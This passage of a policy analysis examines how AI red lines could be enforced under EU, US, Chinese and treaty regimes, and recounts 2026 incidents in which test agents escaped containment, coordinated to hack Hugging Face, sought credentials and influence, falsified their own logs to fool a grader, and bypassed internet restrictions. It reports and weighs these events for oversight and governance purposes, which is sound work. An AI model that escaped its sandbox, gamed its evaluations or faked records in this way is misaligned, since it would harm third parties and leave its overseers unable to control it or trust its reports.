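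Most of these bans are conditional. Police may use live facial recognition to look for a missing child, for example. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) classed 90% of the EU prohibitions it examined as conditional, so few of them hold under all circumstances. But the conditions give an authority definite things to check, which the Beijing lines mostly don't.

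National authorities investigate most suspected breaches. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, handles systems made by the same company as the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The authority that investigates generally also makes the ruling, though in some countries a court has to impose the fine. An independent judge usually becomes involved on appeal. Companies can challenge national decisions in national courts. If the Commission fines the provider of a general-purpose model, the EU's courts in Luxembourg can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

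The newest ban covers systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Individuals can complain to an authority or go directly to court, and fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). In January 2026, during a scandal over such images made with X's chatbot Grok, the Commission opened an investigation under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The specific ban followed eleven months later, which is fast for legislation. It is now in force, but the Commission is still collecting comments on draft guidelines for applying it, so companies don't yet have a final explanation of what it covers.

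Enforcement of the bans also depends on the member states. The Greek copyright agency OPI points out that these states still have to designate their authorities properly and give them enough resources.

### Powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, rather than its ban on social scoring, are relevant to whether a model can copy itself. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among these risks. Most of the Beijing red lines would fit under one of those headings.

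The AI Office can request documents under Article 91 and, if they aren't enough, evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that the Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations on 20 July, including how it gets access to the models. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require safeguards under Article 93. The AI Office can also have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine for a provider at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

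A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Yoshua Bengio is a member, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

"Serious and substantiated concern" is a fairly low standard of proof, better suited to a precautionary order than to a finding of guilt. Still, such an order would come close to a ruling that a model is too dangerous to sell in its current form.

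The Act does not set a level of ability at which a model must come off the market. The most detailed rules are in a code of practice, whose signatories promise not to proceed with a model if its risks are unacceptable. Signatories define "unacceptable" in their own frameworks, which the AI Office can review, so the Commission would often be judging a company by the company's own definition. Schwab and colleagues add that the code binds only its signatories and that no official EU standard for general-purpose models exists yet.

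Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said on 9 October that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She also thought such statements might be marketing. This is simpler and stricter than the Act, which lets a company sell a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough. Under her rule, OpenAI's release of Astra five weeks earlier would have been hard to defend.

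### Many questions and no decision

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq to the 29th. Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*). Mondaq puts the copyright group at more than 30. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The safety questions covered protection against attack, outside testing and monitoring after release, and the Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

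On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from their test environments. Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had filed reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Its staff were still analysing the answers to the first requests.

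Some news reports, including Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), called this an investigation. Virkkunen told reporters in November that investigations were possible but that information requests always come first. In mid-October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a sanction, and Virkkunen's November account gives no sign that this had changed.

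According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. This possible breach looks fairly simple. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission's power to fine model providers began only in August, which may complicate any penalty. A late report would be harder to judge, because the Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days.

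The AI Office may also be short of people. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported a new team of 38. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. If he is right, a ruling could take a long time even where the law is clear.

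### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The European Commission thinks existing EU law is enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Asked in September about calls for new measures, a spokesperson said that the EU had "everything in place". The Commission also told Soares that the duty to control systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

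Several lawyers doubt this. As Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel explains in Soares's article, the Act is a product law whose main concepts are placing a product on the market and putting it into service. It generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, though not tests under real-world conditions. A model that breaks out of a laboratory has affected the real world before anyone has put it on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the incidents raise the question of whether the Act covers such cases.

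In a statement relayed by Punto Informatico, a Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. This is narrower than the view that the rules cover a model's whole life. The two are compatible if the duties cover the earlier life of any model that a company eventually sells. But if a company trained a model, found it too dangerous and never released it, the Commission could, on the official's account, act only after an escape, which is late for a red line about loss of control. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), by contrast, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Only a court can settle which reading is right.

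Other critics accept that the Act applies but doubt it would achieve much. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute considers information requests a necessary first step, but not enough to enforce the law. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a company facing a market restriction can claim to have fixed the problem, or switch off the model and use another. He would like regulators to say what they could demand in advance, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer fixes the safety problems. That power seems more useful for a red line than a recall, which does little about an attack that has already happened.

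### What American states can decide

American states have given their authorities a narrower job. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, keep to it and make no misleading statements about compliance. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, summarises a catastrophic risk as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

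Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation, and a court decides the case. This separates the accuser from the judge more clearly than the EU's system does. But the court would decide whether the developer had kept its own commitments, and a developer whose framework permits a dangerous release complies with the law by following that framework. According to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite, the reporting duty also does not cover near misses, and there is no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to require a report.

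Under New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, too, the question would mostly be whether a developer had followed its own framework and reported its incidents. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further, prohibiting developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court would have had to decide whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. The governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the Global Call's deadline.

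### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law. The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards for any model with High cyber capability, to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

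OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. OpenAI also said that the model had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier and less capable model had already scored highest in the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

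The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors often keep quiet, which protects companies from unproven charges, but the silence also meant that nobody outside the office could tell whether the state had rejected the complaint, was looking into it or had ignored it.

Both sides agreed that the model had reached the High level. A court would have had to interpret a sentence in a company document and then decide who bears the burden of proof when no good test exists. The Midas Project has the better argument on timing, because a company that finds its own rule unclear can clarify it before a release. But companies choose how demanding their frameworks are, so their safest legal response to a ruling against OpenAI would have been to make weaker or vaguer promises. Tyler Johnston,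 who founded the Midas Project, similarly describes SB 53 as a very low floor, since it asks a company to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

### Approval before release in China

Chinese regulators decide whether a service can be released. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads, and it issued the main rules on generative AI in 2023 with six other bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security. A company whose public chatbot could influence opinion or mobilise people has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A technical document from 2024 sets numerical pass marks. For example, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it ought to refuse.

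The test gives a clear pass or fail, but it mainly covers what a chatbot says, including about politics. Chinese standards bodies have also published a framework that discusses loss of control and weapons, but it has no legal force. A regulator that can already block a release would not need much new procedure to enforce a red line on self-replication, if the government wanted one.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

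In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues published a study of whether the laws of 20 "middle powers" could supply material for an international agreement on red lines. Middle powers are economies that have some influence over AI but no frontier developer of their own. The sample includes the EU, the UK, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya.

Five researchers searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July, partly using AI tools. They kept 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that dealt specifically with general-purpose AI, and recorded each relevant provision. They also noted when a full search found nothing on a subject. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

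The researchers found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 restrict a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. Authorities can usually enforce the prohibitions on uses only after somebody has misused a system. None of the 127 states a level of ability at which it takes effect.

The most dangerous AI capabilities have the largest gaps in regulation. One prohibition covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capabilities. Loss of control appears more often, but mostly in ethics documents from the United Arab Emirates, and each government words it differently. The Emirati texts say AI should not hurt or deceive humans autonomously, Indian guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and New South Wales's framework for its own agencies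 includes limits on self-replication.

These counts somewhat overstate the gap because the study excludes defence, national security and general criminal laws that don't mention AI. Building a biological weapon, for example, is already a crime in many countries, whatever tools the builder uses. But those laws target the builder and would rarely reach the company whose model the builder used. One of the researchers, Caio Machado, is at The Future Society, which co-organised the Global Call. The result is inconvenient for that campaign because negotiators would have few national rules to copy, so it is easier to trust.

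Detection is also weak, since 56% of the 127 prohibitions don't specify who would notice a breach. Most of the others leave it to the regulated party or don't name anyone, and only about eight identify an outside monitor. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK AI Security Institute has probably tested more frontier models than any other government body, but it can't make a company change a model.

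## The 2026 incidents as a test of the declared lines

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The break-in would have given a panel on red lines a more urgent case than Fudan's experiments, and it is the best documented of several incidents that year in which a developer's models got into somebody else's computers. There is a good case that the agents crossed the Beijing line on power-seeking. Whether they crossed the one on cyberattacks depends mostly on how much damage they could have done, which is the question outsiders examined least.

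### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a specific flaw in a program to obtain a hidden answer. The company had left off many of the safeguards it applies to its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks probably had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

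Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant them to work alone and offline, but they found a way onto the internet and a place to leave each other messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

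Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden answers, but they wrongly inferred that an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack gained them nothing.

By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained "limited private data" and credentials for the company's messaging platform. On the way, they took over a customer's application on Modal, another cloud company. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and by 19 July had administrator access to a research cluster. Kumari reported in *Decoded* that Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets but was still checking whether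 the attack had affected partners' or customers' data.

### How long disclosure took, and who checked the facts

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July, five days after it began. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Staff connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day, and the company announced its responsibility on 21 July. The announcement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), states that OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally. This seems true but incomplete, since the discovery came three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

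Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a talk OpenAI gave in August that the company learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the attack only after the FBI had been told, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them, according to the security company Patrowl.

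The earlier events took much longer to become public. OpenAI described them on 5 August, twelve weeks after agents first left each other messages, during training, on 12 May. Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board.

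On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their 91-page independent analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The three investigators, whom OpenAI did not pay, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

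Their scope left out much of what a panel would want to know.

| Fact | Main evidence | Did METR and Redwood examine it? |
|---|---|---|
| What instructions the agents had | OpenAI's records | Yes |
| Why the agents attacked, and how they cooperated | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, all supplied by OpenAI | Yes |
| How far the agents got and what they took | Hugging Face's forensic work and OpenAI's logs | No, although they traced the sequence of events |
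| How the behaviour arose in training | OpenAI's logs | No |
| When OpenAI noticed, and how well it responded | OpenAI's account | No |
| Whether better monitoring would have stopped the attack | OpenAI's later analysis | No |

Both companies had other outside help. OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike, and Hugging Face said that forensic specialists had supported its work, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face's records are especially valuable because they come from the victim, but they can't show what instructions the agents had or what had happened inside OpenAI since May.

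Wijk and colleagues checked how complete the material they received was. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. But they could not run the internal model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, did much of the reading for them, and the investigators acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model misled them.

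Even so, the investigation improved on the first public account. OpenAI had written in July that its models were looking for the test's solutions. The investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how to fool the grader, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests.

### The cyberattack line, clause by clause

The Beijing statement rules out any AI system "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A panel would have to decide, at least, what counts as the system, whether it acted autonomously, and whether the harm was serious enough.

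**An AI system.** OpenAI could argue that no single system carried out the attack. One agent found working credentials, another got code running on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds took part. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones in its wider effort to cheat that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time. If each agent counts as a separate system, perhaps none had the prohibited ability.

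It would be strange to accept this defence, because a developer could then get around the line by splitting the work between copies of a model. It makes more sense to apply the line to everything the developer set running, taken together. It also does not matter that the main model was never for sale, since IDAIS wanted governance to prevent breaches by "developed or deployed systems".

The best argument that the models did not act **autonomously** is that people supplied much of what the attack needed. OpenAI's staff told the models to break into software, removed safeguards, launched tens of thousands of agents at once and gave some of them enough computing time to run for days.

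However, nobody picked Hugging Face as a target or directed the steps. The instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw in its own practice program. In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2026), Hugging Face described the attack as driven "end to end" by an autonomous system of agents. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers because nobody had authorised it, then accepted "authorisation" from another agent. The cyberattack line also lacks the exception for human approval that complicates the line on self-replication, so an attack that someone ordered would still count if the system carried it out without help. This clause therefore looks clearly satisfied.

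**Serious financial losses or equivalent harm.** The case for a breach is weakest here, at least if the panel judges by what actually happened. OpenAI's August account mentions limited private data and gives no figure for Hugging Face's losses. The reported harm is far below the thresholds in California's SB 53 and OpenAI's own framework, but those thresholds are for catastrophe, and "serious" could reasonably mean much less.

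The other side can reply that the Beijing line concerns what a system is *able* to do. By OpenAI's account, the agents obtained administrator-level access to several Hugging Face clusters and collected credentials for databases, code and cloud services in four regions. An attacker could have used these to cause a great deal of damage. On this argument, the agents did little harm because they were looking for clues about a test, and a system with the same skills and a different goal would have done much more.

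This is a strong argument, but gaining access is not quite the same as being able to cause serious losses. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion within days, and it might have noticed an openly destructive attack sooner. A few agents declined to take part, and some took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data. A panel would need an estimate of the worst the agents could realistically have done, but the extent of the compromise was outside the independent investigators' scope.

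The ability reading fits the wording of the line better, and a panel that adopted it would probably find a breach. A panel that required actual losses could not find one on the published evidence. The ruling would also depend on which version of a model the panel judged. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure during this test fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. That is reassuring about the product, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the underlying ability.

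The examples in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would give different results. Its cyber line prohibits the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, including those that can carry out a complete attack on hardened targets of that kind. OpenAI's agents got out without being released, and a panel could argue at length over whether a platform for AI models is critical infrastructure. Another example prohibits systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of its alert, so it could shut the agents down, although for eight days it didn't know that it needed to.

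### Did the agents seek power?

The line on power-seeking has no threshold of harm. Under it, no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", so a panel would look at conduct, and the incident record contains many examples. The agents gained administrator access to three sets of computers that they had no permission to control. They also gained influence over each other. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little computing time left to risk failing their own tasks for the group's benefit. OpenAI observed that some agents stopped reasoning about their tasks altogether and sought access and credentials that might be useful to the collective.

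A defender of OpenAI would say that all this served a very modest goal. The agents were trying to get a passing grade, and activity at Hugging Face fell sharply once it produced nothing useful for fooling the grader. The scientists in Beijing were presumably worried about systems that seek lasting control, and the words "take actions *to*" suggest that power has to be the purpose.

That defence is not very convincing. Much of the concern about power-seeking has always been that power is useful for almost any goal, including trivial ones. The fall in activity is also weak evidence of restraint, because many of the agents' runs, including those of all the central coordinators, had ended by then.

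"Unduly" is fairly easy to apply here, though it could have been the hardest word, because the instructions prohibited other approaches and the agents' recorded reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as out of scope or unethical. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% quickly joined it anyway. A panel would have better grounds for finding a breach of this line than of the cyberattack line.

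The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, which bears on the Beijing line against deceiving designers and regulators. At least 96 transcripts contained faked results. The ones investigators found were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated grader, not people. A system crosses the deception line only if it can consistently mislead its designers about the danger it poses, which this evidence doesn't show. But because agents may falsify their logs, a panel could not take them at face value.

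### The other incidents

The remaining cases are harder to judge, mainly because most of the facts come from Anthropic, whose models were involved. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, as Reuters noted in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

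The misconfiguration could affect a ruling. If a faulty test presents a real computer as a practice target, a model that attacks it may be following its instructions. That would be a good defence to a charge of power-seeking but a poor one under the cyberattack line, which concerns a system's ability to carry out an attack, regardless of whether it identified the target as real.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the resulting pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Access to an Australian Medicare portal in June was also disclosed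 in September, at least two months after it happened.

| Case | When it happened | When it became public | Reading against the Beijing lines | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July, after precursors from May | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role); 5 August (the precursors) | Power-seeking: probably crossed. Cyberattacks: crossed on the ability reading, not shown on actual losses | Training pauses, outside investigation, Senate inquiry |
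| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | 30 July | Cyberattacks: arguable, depending on what harm the models could have done. Power-seeking: doubtful if the test misidentified its targets | Anthropic suspended some tests and training |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | September | Cyberattacks: crossed only if the system could have caused serious harm unaided | Parliamentary hearing |
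| OpenAI agents and US government sites | Summer | September | Probing alone is not clearly an attack | Wider pause at OpenAI, in the Associated Press account |
| OpenAI agent and an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | Power-seeking: weak case, since the agent gained little | OpenAI stopped the run and widened its pause |

These are unlikely to be all the relevant cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Most of these probably come nowhere near a red line, but someone would have to decide which ones do.

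### What followed, and who claimed to judge a breach

The companies responded fastest. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model, restricted access to it, and paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the models it planned to deploy. After the September incident, it announced a much broader pause on most other work in which its most capable models use tools. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

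These were expensive decisions, and they resemble what a panel might order after a ruling. But the companies chose the scope and length of the pauses themselves, and presented them as safety measures, not as penalties for crossing a line. In July, OpenAI promised to take the incident to its internal safety committees under its Preparedness Framework. Of all the responses, this was the closest to judging the attack against a stated threshold. OpenAI did not report a result in its August account, and the Critical designation it made in September concerned a different model, Astra.

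US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A senator can demand documents and publicly embarrass a company, but cannot formally find that it broke a rule. The Australian parliamentary hearing was also a way to gather evidence.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, has more power. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation might produce a finding against a company, but under American law, not under any declared red line. It may not be a response to the attack, since Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role.

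Others used the attack to argue for new rules. Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent safety testing and disclosure, according to Carrier Management. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and examine training data. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* suggested a law requiring companies to submit to such investigations and give investigators the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has. The board would be a good model for fact-finding but a limited one for enforcement, because it determines the probable cause of a crash and leaves liability to others.

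No signatory of the Beijing statement and no official body appears to have declared that any of these incidents crossed a red line. Yoshua Bengio, who co-founded the Dialogues that produced the cyberattack line, called the Hugging Face attack "deeply concerning" and a "wake-up call", according to The Indian Express's *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. He asked for urgent action to prevent more attacks like it but did not cite the line. The Global Call's organisers had not added the attack to their public answers by 27 July, only six days after OpenAI's announcement.

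Chinese state-directed coverage was prominent and strongly worded but mentioned no policy measures or governance frameworks, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. A monitor on the OECD's website classified the attack as an AI incident, on the grounds that a malfunction had led directly to harm. But an AI system wrote that entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), and the page carries a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

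The scientists may have thought that a warning would persuade more people than an accusation. Accusing OpenAI of a breach would also have been awkward, because the company never signed the line and nobody has defined its key words. Still, the signatories of the Beijing text could hardly have expected a better opportunity to use it, and in their October letter they asked for new containment standards instead.

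### Engineering failure or misaligned models?

OpenAI's own account gives considerable support to LeCun's view that the incidents were mainly engineering failures. For these tests, the company had not switched on its monitoring of the models' reasoning. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff had also seen warning signs in May that nobody followed up properly.

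OpenAI itself concluded that the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Alignment means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. Attempts to cheat and to communicate without permission had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and the training had rewarded some of the cheating. Stronger isolation might have contained the agents, but they would still have been trying to get out. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one.

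Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, agrees with LeCun that the fault is human but wants a different remedy. She objects to calling the agents reckless, because their behaviour is evidence about the developer's testing and containment. She argues that treating such incidents as unavoidable side effects of progress hides a business decision to invest too little in both. She wants companies to be required to test and report, and to be liable for foreseeable harm.

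The dispute over the cause would matter less to a panel's ruling than to its response. The cyberattack line has no exception for a badly isolated test, so LeCun could be entirely right about the cause and the system could still have crossed the line. If the main fault lay in the isolation, OpenAI could reasonably resume work once it had fixed the isolation and an outsider had checked the fix. If the model's training was also at fault, the panel would need evidence that later models had lost the tendency, which is much harder to obtain when the agents have already practised faking their own records.

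## How existing treaties decide that a party is in breach

Nobody had the job of deciding whether OpenAI's agents crossed a line at Hugging Face. Governments have given someone at least part of that job under five treaty regimes, which cover nuclear material, chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear tests and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The regimes differ considerably in who finds the facts, who rules on a breach and who responds. Their records are more instructive than their texts, because procedures that look complete on paper have often stalled when a powerful state had a reason to obstruct them.

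### Nuclear safeguards and Iran

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards. These are the inspections and records of nuclear material that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that the material stays in peaceful use.

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board decides by simple majority whether a breach has occurred. If it finds one, it tells the state to correct the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* points out that the Board can make the finding, tell the state to correct the breach and report it all at once or one after another.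 With Iran, the Board has twice let months pass between the finding and the report. The Board can also cut off the IAEA's technical help, and the full membership can suspend a persistent offender's rights by a two-thirds vote. The Security Council decides on any sanctions.

The IAEA's Board of Governors rules on non-compliance but has no agreed definition of it. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, finds this surprising, given that a ruling can bring a country before the Security Council. He argues that non-compliance should mean a material breach, one that defeats the purpose of the agreement. The clearest case is diversion, or using nuclear material for weapons. But inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb. The diplomats who drafted the standard safeguards agreement in the early 1970s knew this, so they allowed the Board to report a state if the IAEA "is not able to verify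 that there has been no diversion".

Carlson doesn't think this lets the Board find a state in breach merely because the Board lacks information. He thinks the evidence must make diversion more likely than not, and the Board must first give the state every reasonable chance to explain itself. But a state that refuses to cooperate can be in breach for the refusal alone, whatever it did with the material. This rule about refusal is close to the burden of proof the Beijing scientists wanted to put on AI developers, and it deals sensibly with a party that hides the evidence.

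The missing definition also leaves room for leniency. The Board dealt with South Korea in 2004 and Egypt a few years later, both of which had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. It considered the breaches very serious but did not find either country non-compliant. Carlson mentions poor training and weak national regulators in both cases, which may well be the full explanation. But both countries were also partners of the United States, and without a definition an outsider can't easily tell good judgement from favouritism.

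Iran has been through the whole procedure twice.

| Date | The Board's decision | For, against, abstaining | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Iran is in non-compliance | 22, 1, 12 | Abstained |
| 4 February 2006 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 27, 3, 5 | In favour |
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is in non-compliance | 19, 3, 11 | Against |
| 9 September 2026 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23, 3, 8 | Against |

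The procedure worked the first time, but slowly. In November 2003, the director general set out Iran's failures to declare material and facilities. The Board took 22 months to call them non-compliance and still put off reporting them to the Security Council, as the resolution's text in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005) shows. By the second vote, recorded in Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006), Russia and China were now in favour. The Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not. The Council suspended the sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal.

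The later case began with uranium particles that inspectors had found at sites Iran never declared. In its June 2025 resolution, the IAEA Board (2025) listed five earlier resolutions, going back to June 2020, that had asked Iran to cooperate. It also accused Iran of "sanitizing locations" and of failing to explain the particles credibly. The finding of non-compliance passed by 19 votes to three, according to UN Geneva (2025). AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) lists the opponents as China, Russia and Burkina Faso.

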